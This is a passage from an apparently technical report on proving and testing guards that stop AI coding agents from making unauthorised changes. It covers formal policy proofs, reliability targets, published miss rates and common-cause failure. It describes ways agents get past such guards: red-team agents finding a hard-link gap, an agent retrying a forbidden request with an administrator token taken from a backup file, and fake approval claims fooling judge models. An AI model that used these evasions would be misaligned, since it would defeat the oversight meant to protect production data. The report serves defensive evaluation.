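- A change under rule 3 has an engineer's approval.
- A change under rule 1 is harmless only if no table with a "test_" name contains production records.

The last step relies on a second invariant, that production records never end up in a table with a "test_" name. Rule 2 can break this invariant, so the proof fails there, and the failure points to the two-step sequence that deletes the orders.

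The engineer might change rule 2 so that the agent cannot choose a new name beginning with "test_". The proof would then fail at rule 3, because an engineer could approve the same renaming without realising that the later deletion would need no approval. If the policy forbids renaming production tables in this way, even with approval, the proof succeeds for both invariants.

Cedar's analyses would not detect this error because they examine one request at a time. The proof has to cover sequences of any length and account for what earlier actions changed.

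### Tether: proofs about sequences of actions

*Tether*, from researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities, applies this kind of proof to a guard for coding agents. Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and holds its network requests. It then uses the operating system's records to infer what the command did, and applies the policy to determine whether those effects may become permanent.

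Tether builds its policy language inside Lean. The guard runs the same definitions that the proofs cover, so unlike Cedar's engine, it has no separate production version that could differ from the model. Every file and network address carries a label that records how confidential its contents are and whether they come from a trusted source. Tether describes what a command did as a series of abstract actions, drawn from eleven kinds. Some actions, such as copying a file, update the labels. Uploading doesn't change them, but the policy can check them before allowing the upload.

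Suppose an agent may upload a status report to an outside website but must not send out a confidential list of servers. If the agent copies the list over the report, the report inherits the list's "sensitive" label, and an upload command that was allowed before the copy now fails. The rule still works if the agent passes the list through several temporary files, because each copy inherits the label.

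The researchers proved four properties of the engine for any policy in the language:

- Adding a permissive rule to a policy can't override a refusal by one of its existing rules.
- When one policy requires another, nothing in the first can override a refusal by the second.
- The order of the rules and of the included policies makes no difference.
- A refused action leaves the labels and the agent's recorded privileges unchanged.

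They also proved seven invariants for the policy they tested, which has 24 rules and many exceptions. One is that secret data never enters the agent's context (the text the model reads) if none was there at the start. Another is that secret data goes only to local machines, while sensitive data can also go to the application's own services. Under two others, an agent that has read sensitive or untrusted material can no longer gain extra privileges or edit protected files, except cached ones. The remaining three protect system files that have no exemption, stop data from going to blocked addresses, and limit the agent to local services and permitted addresses if the user has listed any. The proofs hold for sequences of any length.

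A language model drafts these proofs, and Lean checks every step and rejects faulty ones. People still need to read the invariants, since Lean cannot check whether they express what the user wants.

The researchers trust many components without proof, including the operating system's kernel, the tool that traces commands, the temporary file system, the network proxy, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime. They also trust the code that infers abstract actions from the operating system's records. The theorems apply to those abstract actions, so if the code fails to detect that data was copied, the copy does not receive the data's label, and the guard can allow a prohibited upload without violating any theorem.

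### Testing the translation

Translation has caused problems even for Cedar's carefully built engine. In July 2026, two vulnerability databases published flaws in CedarJava, which lets Java programs use Cedar. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-55773 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database, CedarJava did not properly escape quotation marks and backslashes when it turned values into policy text. If an application built rules from user-supplied text, a user could add "or true" to a permission to make it unconditional, or "and false" to a prohibition to disable it.

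OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) describes the other flaw. CedarJava sent requests to the Rust engine in a format that reserves certain names for references to users or resources, but it did not stop applications from using those names in ordinary data. Someone who controlled the names in a request could therefore make the engine treat a plain record as a reference to a real user or resource. Both flaws affect only applications that handle outside data in particular ways, and the developers have fixed them. Proofs about Cedar's model could not have exposed either flaw, because both arise before the engine starts evaluating the request. Static analysis could plausibly have found the first by tracing user-supplied text into the policy.

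A common format for actions reduces the number of translations a company has to check. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification defines a standard description of an agent's action that different policy engines can read. Microsoft also publishes tests to confirm that its software for different programming languages returns the same verdict on the same description. These tests would catch a version that applies the rules differently, but not a harness that describes the action wrongly, because every version would receive the same wrong description and return the same verdict.

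Tether's developers looked for errors of this kind with a form of differential testing. A program generates a series of file operations, such as copying a sensitive file twice and then uploading it. The program sends the correct abstract actions directly to the policy engine and records the decision and the final labels. It also turns the same operations into a real script, choosing at random among the many ways Linux can move data. Tether runs the script, infers the actions itself, and should reach the same decision and labels.

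They also told an AI agent to get past the guard, in ten tasks with up to 15 rounds each. Among other gaps, the agent found that Tether overlooked hard links, which give a file a second name. Over three versions of Tether, the agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0%. The repairs worked against this agent, but the result is weaker evidence about other attackers, because the developers had fixed the gaps that this one found, and a second model discarded any attack that it judged to be outside Tether's scope.

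When Tether lacks the information to determine exactly how data moved, it treats any possible flow as a real one. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. This makes misses less likely but causes some false blocks.

### How much of the problem Tether covered

The researchers replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, in which agents do software or system administration tasks and some also pursue a harmful side task. On MonitoringBenchHonest, Tether blocked all 199 harmful runs and 5 of 218 harmless ones (2.3%). On LinuxArena, it blocked all 145 harmful runs and 69 of 1,372 harmless ones (5.0%).

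The researchers selected all 199 and all 145 harmful runs to be in scope. They excluded runs they could not replay, then kept only those in which every action ran in the foreground, Tether could trace it, and the policy language had a term for it. The perfect score therefore means that Tether stopped every attack in a sample limited to the kinds it can represent.

Many other runs fell outside these limits. The researchers judged that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs could only be assessed by examining content, such as whether an agent had put malicious code in a file it was allowed to edit. No formal monitor can do that. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involved background processes or databases. Tether can detect these and either refuse them all or ask the user, but it doesn't yet track what happens inside them.

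Of the 74 harmless runs counted as false blocks, the researchers consider 57 to be correct refusals, because they involved unrequested edits to protected files or contact with addresses that the task had not listed. The other 17 were blocked because of commands such as a search of the whole disk, which opens secret files even if the agent doesn't need them. Results on new tasks could be worse, because the researchers refined the policy by running it on benchmark recordings until it no longer blocked too many harmless runs.

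For comparison, they ran the same recordings through Auto Mode, the model-based guard in Anthropic's Claude Code. It stopped 91.6% of the harmful runs and blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. When the researchers gave it Tether's policy, it blocked only 3.5% of harmless runs, fewer than Tether did overall, but it also stopped slightly fewer harmful runs (89.2%). It did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts. The choice of runs favours Tether, though, because it leaves out attacks that require judging content, which a model might handle better.

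For the software company, the main limitation is databases. Its coding agent needs to query the production database to fix the sales report, so the guard can't refuse every database connection. The company needs a guard that can translate individual database commands, and it has to test that translation itself. It could adapt Tether's method by generating thousands of commands, including nested ones, several statements on one line and unusual spellings. For each command, a program would compare the guard's description with a record of what the command changed in a disposable copy of the database. If the guard describes a command as reading the sales table but the command altered the customer table, the company has found a translation error that no proof about the rules would have revealed.

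## Setting a reliability target and testing against it

Production data can still change without authorization if a command skips the guard, arrives while the guard is down, or gets past its rules. To judge whether the guard is good enough, the software company has to combine the probabilities of these failures into one number, compare it with a target, and gather evidence that the number is right.

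### The chance that a prohibited action goes through

The guard stops a prohibited action only if the action reaches it, the guard is in service at that moment, and it decides correctly. Let c be the coverage, here the share of prohibited attempts that reach the guard. Let u be the share of time when the guard is down and failing open, meaning that it lets actions through, and let m be the miss rate. The guard then stops a share c(1 − u)(1 − m) of the attempts, and the rest go through:

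probability of failure on demand = 1 − c(1 − u)(1 − m)

Suppose 1% of the coding agent's prohibited attempts take a route the guard does not check, such as an old maintenance script with its own database password. The guard is down and failing open for 0.1% of the time, about nine hours a year, and it misses 1% of the prohibited commands it examines. The probability of failure on demand is 1 − 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.99, or about 0.021. With 365 attempts a year, about 7.6 unauthorised changes go through, twice as many as from misses alone. (This assumes that the company now tests the guard after every policy update, so faulty updates no longer add four more.)

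If the company wants no more than one unauthorised change in ten years, it can tolerate an average of 0.1 a year. At 365 attempts a year, the target failure rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ per attempt, or one in 3,650.

| Situation | Probability of failure on demand | Unauthorised changes a year |
|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 0.021 | 7.6 |
| Perfect rules, same coverage and downtime | 0.011 | 4.0 |
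| Full coverage, same rules and downtime | 0.011 | 4.0 |
| Perfect rules and full coverage | 0.001 | 0.37 |
| Target | 0.00027 | 0.1 |

Even with perfect rules and full coverage, the company would miss its target, because nine hours of downtime a year is more than three times what the target allows. It would also have to cut that downtime or block everything while the guard is down.

The three figures have to describe prohibited attempts, not all of the agent's calls. For example, an attacker who can crash the guard before each attempt makes u close to 1 for those attempts, even if outages are normally rare.

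The target also depends on how often the agent attempts something prohibited, which the company has to measure. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports an experiment with coding agents in which a gate refused prohibited requests in 5 of 90 steps. One agent made the same forbidden request seven times, trying different credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file. Those requests could count as one demand on the guard or seven, depending on how the guard works. A rule-based guard that ignores the credential returns the same result for all seven, so they count as one demand. A model-based guard may evaluate each request separately, and if each had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the agent would have a nearly 7% chance of succeeding at least once.

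### Safety integrity levels

Industrial engineers set reliability targets with IEC 61508, the international standard for safety systems that contain programmable electronics. The standard requires them to quantify the risk and reduce it until it is acceptable. Ladkin (2011) explains in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* that this approach was new in the late 1990s, and that engineers had previously tried to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong.

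The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the most demanding. Each level has two numerical ranges, which PR electronics, a maker of industrial instruments, lists as follows:

| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
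| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Which column applies depends on how often the safety system has to act. Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation* defines low-demand mode as no more than one demand a year and no more than two for every proof test (a periodic check that the equipment still works). If a typical low-demand system, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system, breaks, engineers have a good chance of finding the fault in the next test before anyone needs the system. When demands come every day, the next demand will probably come before the next test, so a dangerous failure soon leads to harm. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level* explains that the standard therefore treats the rate of dangerous failures in high-demand mode as equal to the rate of harm.

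The coding agent attempts a prohibited change about once a day, so its guard operates in high-demand mode. One unauthorised change in ten years is one in 87,600 hours, or 1.14 × 10⁻⁵ an hour. This rate is slightly too high for SIL 1, the weakest level, which allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. If the company mistakenly compared the probability of failure per attempt, 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, with the low-demand column, it would claim SIL 3 for a guard that doesn't reach SIL 1.

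Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, points out that other layers of protection can reduce the demand on one safety function enough that high-demand mode no longer applies. To use the low-demand column, the software company would need other safeguards that stop all but one of the 365 attempts a year. It would also have to show that an attacker could not increase the number that get through.

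Meeting the number alone would not qualify the guard for a SIL, because the standard also constrains how engineers design and develop the system. The company can still use the levels for comparison. They show that a promise of one unauthorised change in ten years is modest by the standards of industrial safety equipment, though it may sound ambitious for an AI agent.

### How many tests are enough

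Suppose the company sends n prohibited test commands and the guard stops them all. If the true probability of failure on demand is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. By the usual convention, the company rules out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the largest remaining value is the one for which np = 3, so the 95% upper bound is:

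p ≤ 3/n, approximately

The company needs about 10,900 tests without a failure to lower this bound to the target of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. Waiting for the agent's own prohibited attempts, at one a day, would take 30 years.

Other formulas give slightly different answers. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) reports zero false blocks in 10,000 samples and uses the Wilson interval, a more cautious formula, to get an upper bound of 3.84 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁴ from the rule above. Under the Wilson interval, the company would need about 14,000 tests. An assessor should ask which formula a company used, but how the company chose its tests matters much more.

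A guard that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires 10,900 attempts without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a guard would need a failure rate almost 30 times lower than the target. The company could design the test to allow one failure, but would then need about 17,300 attempts to support the same claim.

Sending commands directly to the guard measures only its miss rate. Even if the guard missed none of 10,900 such commands, it could still have outages or leave some routes unchecked. To measure the overall probability of failure, the company has to start the tests inside the sandbox, at random times and by the routes the agent would use, and check the effects on a disposable copy of the database.

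The tests must also be representative, with a mix of prohibited commands that matches what the agent will attempt in service. The guard's log lists hundreds of real attempts that could serve as test cases, but it identifies as prohibited only the ones the guard blocked. A rule-based guard would pass every test drawn from those blocked attempts. The company also needs the attempts the guard missed, which it can find by comparing the database's own record of changes with the engineers' approvals.

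Generating thousands of variations on a few commands does not solve the problem either. If a program makes 10,900 tests by changing the table names in 50 templates, the result may be closer to 50 independent tests than to 10,900.

### AEGIS and the 48 attacks

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) shows how far a small test can support a claim. It describes a guard that intercepts each tool call before it runs and extracts all the text from its arguments, including deeply nested text. The guard compares this text with 22 patterns of known attacks, applies the company's policy, and then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person to decide.

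AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks it was tested on, which covered seven categories. A guard that missed 6% of such attacks would still have about a 5% chance of blocking all 48, so the result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%. For the coding agent, a 6% miss rate would mean 22 unauthorised changes a year. The evidence for individual categories is weaker. Only two of the attacks tried to send data out, and a guard that missed three-quarters of such attacks would block both about 6% of the time.

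Even the 6% bound is valid only if the 48 attacks are a random sample of what AEGIS will face. Yuan and colleagues selected them from published attack techniques and earlier benchmarks, and AEGIS looks for known techniques. They acknowledge that AEGIS may miss new variants and does not protect against calls that bypass its interception code. The test is good evidence that AEGIS does what its designers intended, but it provides little evidence about the miss rate in service.

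AEGIS also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries containing the word "or", which made them resemble a common attack. The coding agent makes 10,000 calls a day, so the same rate would mean 120 false blocks a day, and perhaps more because so much of its work involves databases. Yuan and colleagues suggest exceptions for particular tools. Each exception might reduce false blocks but also let some attacks through, so the company would have to measure both rates again.

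### The limits of testing

Engineers knew the limits of this method long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight control system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. At that rate, testers would expect to run one copy for 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see one failure. Butler and Finelli call failure rates below 10⁻⁷ an hour "ultrareliable" and conclude that no feasible amount of testing can establish them for life-critical real-time software.

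The company's target of about 10⁻⁵ an hour is in the range Butler and Finelli call moderate. Its guard is also easier to test than a flight controller because demands on it are rare but each test is quick. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same ultrareliable target falls to 1.3 years. At one second per test, the company could finish its 10,900 tests in about three hours.

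But they warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Someone has to confirm that each of the 10,900 commands is prohibited, which is quick for an unapproved deletion but slow when the rule requires judgement.

Ambitious targets soon require a very large number of tests again. Suppose a thousand companies use the same guard, each with one prohibited attempt a day, and its developer wants to promise an average of no more than one unauthorised change in ten years across all of them. The required probability of failure per attempt falls to 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, and the developer needs nearly 11 million representative tests without a failure.

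According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000, if there is no other evidence about it. The same reasoning applies to counts of demands, so after 10,900 clean tests the company has an even chance of getting through the next 10,900 attempts without a failure. To justify much more confidence, it needs strong evidence from another source.

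A good record on earlier projects provides only limited evidence that a new guard will be reliable. One formula gives a team that has succeeded n times out of n a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again, so after ten reliable guards there would still be about an 8% chance that the next one falls short. Even this estimate assumes that the new guard closely resembles the old ones.

If test number 9,000 fails, an engineer can fix the fault, but the fix might introduce a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to gain confidence in the fix is to run the software for a long time without a failure. The cautious course for the company is to restart the test count from zero after each fix. The same is true when it changes the policy or replaces the language model, since a new model may attempt a different mix of commands.

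Finding and fixing faults gets harder as the software improves. In one command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing made the time between failures less than four times as long. Testers tend to find the faults that show up often, which leaves the rare ones. Data from some large systems showed that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

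According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4 but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability. The software company can reasonably use statistical tests for its own target, but it should not extrapolate from them to a claim a thousand times stronger.

### When somebody chooses the demands

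The 3/n bound applies to attempts drawn at random from the same mix as the tests, so it fails when an attacker chooses the attempts. Suppose the guard misses one kind of command, which accounts for one in 100,000 of the agent's usual prohibited attempts. The guard has about a 90% chance of passing all 10,900 tests. An attacker who can try ten commands a second against a copy of the guard would need about three hours on average to find the gap, even if he guessed at random. He could then use that kind of command in every attack, and the guard's probability of failure on demand for his attacks would be 1.

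More random tests would not help much, because the bound depends on how often a gap comes up, and an attacker can control that. An agent that keeps looking for a way around each refusal causes the same problem.

In adversarial testing, the company has people or AI agents look for gaps in the guard. The company can fix any gap they find. If they find none, how much that shows depends on their skill, how long they tried and what they knew about the guard. For example, if three specialists with the source code fail to get past the guard in two weeks, that is useful evidence about attackers of similar ability, but nobody can calculate a miss rate for other attackers from it.

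Testers who find gaps can also help check the repairs if they hold some attacks back. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did this with Claude Code's auto mode, the model-based guard that Tether's developers used for comparison. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo shared some successful attacks and kept others secret. The changed guard caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, which shows that the repairs did more than block the attacks Anthropic had seen. It also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

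A result with no successful attacks can be misleading too. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each against Claude models with auto mode on, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Applying the 3/n rule with n = 720 would be wrong because the attempts repeated only 72 different attacks and so were not independent. The test also provides little evidence of how well the guard works, because fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with the guard off.

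### Published rates for a model-based guard

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that simple rules let through actions such as reading files and editing files inside the project. A language model judges everything else in two stages. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it decides to block, it considers the action again, reasoning step by step.

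| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Attempts to send data out missed (1,000 generated cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false blocks but misses more prohibited attempts. If the coding agent used this guard and the rates carried over, which they might not, the full version would cause about 40 false blocks a day and miss 62 of the 365 prohibited attempts a year. The quick check alone would miss about 24 a year but cause 850 false blocks a day, which most companies would find intolerable.

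The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude tried to do more than an Anthropic employee wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It is still Anthropic's most relevant figure for the software company, because the cases come from real work and resemble the agent's own mistakes. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

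Later figures vary with the test. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. Auto mode failed to block 11% of these commands. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary, reports that an outside stress test with deliberately ambiguous requests found a miss rate of 81%. Changes to the guard between tests may explain some of this variation, but the difficulty of the cases probably matters more, so a miss rate means little unless the developer also describes the actions tested.

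The testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They worked in a test environment with none of their own data at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, the result should worry a company whose policy relies on approvals, because a database change that an engineer approves without reading counts as authorised, and the guard will let it through.

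Anthropic recommends that people still manually review Claude's actions when they involve high-stakes changes to production systems, so it does not present auto mode as enough for the software company's purpose.

### What a guard can guarantee

A better model would lower these rates, but some limits apply to any guard. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows what a guard can guarantee if it must decide before each irreversible action. Its example is an assistant that sends emails and makes payments under three rules: keep the daily total paid to each recipient below a limit, send nothing after the user withdraws access, and never email personal information to anyone not on an approved list.

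Ordinary code can enforce the payment limit and the withdrawal of access with no misses and no false blocks. Ray proves that a policy can be enforced this way only if every violation happens at a definite step and the guard can keep the records needed to recognise that step before it happens. The facts the guard relies on, such as the date and the amount, must also be correct.

Some sensible policies fail this condition, such as a rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation. When the assistant proposes a payment, the guard can't determine whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment and no confirmation comes, it can't take the money back, but if it blocks the payment, it may stop one that would have complied.

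Ray also shows that making a policy language more powerful can make policies harder to analyse. If rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, no program can determine for every possible policy whether it forbids anything. A program can do this for a more restricted language that still covers payment limits, quotas and withdrawn access. A company that wants to analyse its policy therefore has a reason to keep the language simple.

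#### Rules that need judgement

The rule about personal information is different because it requires a judgment about what counts as personal. For such a rule, Ray uses a standard result in statistics. Given what the guard can observe about one proposed action, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate. No combination of checks on the same information can beat that rate, so improving on it requires more information.

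Ray used 123 pairs of identical actions to show that knowing the source of a request can help a guard. In each pair, one request came from a trusted user and the other from untrusted text returned by a tool. A guard that sees only the action can do no better than guess which is unauthorised. When the source was included, a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) rated the unauthorised action as more suspicious in 96.7% of pairs, but a model with half a billion parameters still did no better than chance.

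Giving a judging model more information can also give an attacker more ways to mislead it. Auto mode's judging model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the tools' outputs so that they can't persuade it to approve something. In Ray's own experiments, 11 models judged text to which he had added a short, false claim that an administrator had already approved the action. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of them.

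#### A certificate and its price

A developer can use conformal calibration to get a statistical guarantee for a model-based guard. The developer collects examples of violations, has the model give each one a suspicion score, and sets the blocking threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them. If violations in deployment resemble the examples, the average miss rate stays below a chosen limit. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the guard may then have to block almost everything.

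Ray applied the method to 23 models. With a limit of 5%, the only threshold the method could certify for any of them was one that blocked every action. With a limit of 10%, one model, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of harmless requests. The models had only brief instructions to judge, so they might do better with full context.

Having too few examples was probably part of the problem. The standard method counts one extra miss as a precaution, so with n examples it cannot certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1). Ray had 35 violations and used about half at a time, which was slightly too few to certify a 5% miss rate even for a perfect model. To certify the software company's target of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ for the miss rate alone, a developer would need about 3,650 examples of real violations.

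The certificate also does not hold under attack. Ray proves that if an attacker can raise the miss rate, the bound on the chance of a violation during a task can rise by up to that increase times the number of steps. If the limit is 5% and an attacker can add 20 percentage points at each of ten steps, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. A developer can restore the guarantee by calibrating to a stricter limit, but only after establishing the most an attacker could add. Ray's experiments, like other adversarial tests, can only give a lower bound on that amount.

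#### When a refusal changes what happens next

A list of test cases also leaves out how the agent reacts to a refusal. Ray ran an agent through 949 simulated tasks with hidden attacks, first without a guard and then with each of two guards. One guard cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. The other blocked 12% of calls and cut successful attacks to 30, a reduction that could have been due to chance.

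He then compared 389 of the tasks one by one. The lighter guard prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. Still, a developer who scored the guard only on recorded actions could not have discovered these new failures, because the agent acts differently after a refusal. The software company should therefore run complete tasks with and without the guard, in addition to its 10,900 separate commands.

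Code can enforce the company's main rule exactly, because the guard can look up whether an engineer approved a particular command. If the company instead allowed any change that "the engineer would probably want", it would need a model-based guard, and Anthropic's figures suggest that such a guard would fall far short of the target.

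## Deciding whether a second guard would help

The software company's guard misses 1% of the prohibited commands it examines. The company could add a second guard and run a command only if both allow it. If the new guard also misses 1%, and the two make their mistakes independently, both will miss the same command about once in 10,000 attempts (0.01 × 0.01). At 365 attempts a year, the company would expect one unauthorised change in about 27 years, which easily meets its target of one in ten years.

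Adding more layers lowers the calculated chance of failure further. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same calculation to AI safety techniques in general. If each technique fails 1% of the time and harm occurs only if all of them fail, five techniques reduce the chance of harm to one in ten billion. This result depends on the techniques failing independently, and the paper examines whether they do.

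### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several safeguards fail together. For example, both of the company's guards might parse database commands with the same library, which might miss the second statement on a line. Both might rely on an identity service that reports an approval nobody gave, or the same engineer might have misunderstood the rule that both enforce.

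The beta-factor model is a simple way to put a number on this. Suppose each guard misses a share p of prohibited commands, and a share b of those misses comes from causes that affect both guards. Each guard then misses bp of the commands for shared reasons and (1 − b)p for reasons of its own. Both miss a command if a shared cause is at work, or if their separate failures happen to coincide:

joint miss rate = bp + ((1 − b)p)²

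With p at 1%, and assuming for now that every command reaches both guards, the model gives these results:

| Share of misses with a common cause (b) | Joint miss rate | Unauthorised changes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| 1.8% | 0.00027 | 0.1 (the target) |
| 10% | 0.0011 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.005 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 3.65 |

When b is 10%, the second guard still prevents almost 90% of the unauthorised changes, but the joint miss rate is ten times what the simple multiplication gave. The first term accounts for over 90% of the joint misses, so improving either guard's separate weaknesses would hardly help. To meet its target, the company has to keep b below about 1.8%.

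### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers once hoped that versions of the same program written by separate teams would fail independently. In N-version programming, these versions run side by side and a voter takes the majority answer. Some proponents expected this to reduce the need for testing.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work together. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After the programs passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

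Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, more than one program failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Their counts also give a rough value for b. When one program failed, another picked at random failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time, compared with about 0.05% if failures were independent. The 1.8% figure is the most the company can tolerate, but it is an average over very different pairs. One program failed 97 times, and on 94 of those inputs a program from the other university failed too.

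Some of the shared failures came from programmers making the same mistake. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not always with a computer's limited precision. Other shared failures came from faults that looked unrelated, so an engineer can't rule out joint failures by checking that two guards contain no identical errors.

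Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that some demands are harder than others. Suppose two guards share no code or staff, and 90% of prohibited commands are plain while 10% are obscure. If each guard misses 0.1% of the plain commands and 9.1% of the obscure ones, it misses 1% overall. Even if the guards err independently on any given command, about 0.083% of prohibited commands (0.1 × 0.091²) get past both. That is about eight times the 0.01% predicted by multiplying the guards' overall miss rates.

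#### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment as a casual classroom exercise with too little testing. They argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults, and said that their own experiments had produced very few identical ones.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on average seven times in 10,000 runs, a lower rate than in any of the critics' experiments that had reported one. They also said the critics had counted identical faults, although what matters is whether programs fail on the same input, and had published no test of independence. A NASA-led team had meanwhile tested 20 programs from four universities and also found that the failures were not independent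 (*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*). One of the critics had worked on that study.

The reply is convincing on independence, but it does not show how strongly failures coincide in other software. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied. Redundancy still helped in their experiment. Groups of three programs failed about four times in 100,000 runs on average, about one-seventeenth as often as a single program.

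Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying the method again because language models have made programs easy to write. If the software company asked one model for ten versions of its guard, they might all contain the same misreading of the policy, whereas Knight and Leveson at least had 27 different authors.

A second guard also doesn't reduce the testing needed to prove the target. The company still needs about 10,900 representative commands without a joint miss. It can avoid this only by assuming that the guards fail independently, which is in doubt. Butler and Finelli make a similar objection for much stricter targets in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* and conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption.

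### When one guard might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case where multiplying probabilities is legitimate. They started from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer might reasonably argue that its design has no faults.

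Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let pA be the chance that A fails on a given demand, and let pB be the chance that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

1. The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, because a perfect B would always act.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does.
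3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about B and doesn't change from one demand to the next. If pA and pB are known, A's failure on one demand therefore gives no information about it, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

chance that the pair fails ≤ pA × pB

The third step doesn't work for two ordinary guards, because whether each one fails depends on the command, and an obscure command is more likely to defeat both.

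Suppose the company adds a tiny guard that compares each command, character by character, with the text an engineer approved. The guard does not parse the command or judge its effects. If an assessor puts the chance of a relevant fault in this guard at 1%, the bound is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

The average is about 0.04 unauthorised changes a year, the same as in the earlier calculation, but the risk is different because no single company would experience that average. There is a 99% chance that the tiny guard is perfect and the pair never misses anything, and a 1% chance that it is imperfect and as many as 3.65 unauthorised changes could go through every year.

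If an attacker finds a way past A that works every time, pA rises to 1, but the attacker still needs a fault in B, so the bound rises only to 1%.

#### What "perfect" leaves out

Perfection here means that the design never fails in a way that matters for safety. A proof that the code matches its written specification is evidence of this, but the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby exclude hardware failures and treat unnecessary activations separately. A claim that a guard is perfect does not cover commands that never reach it.

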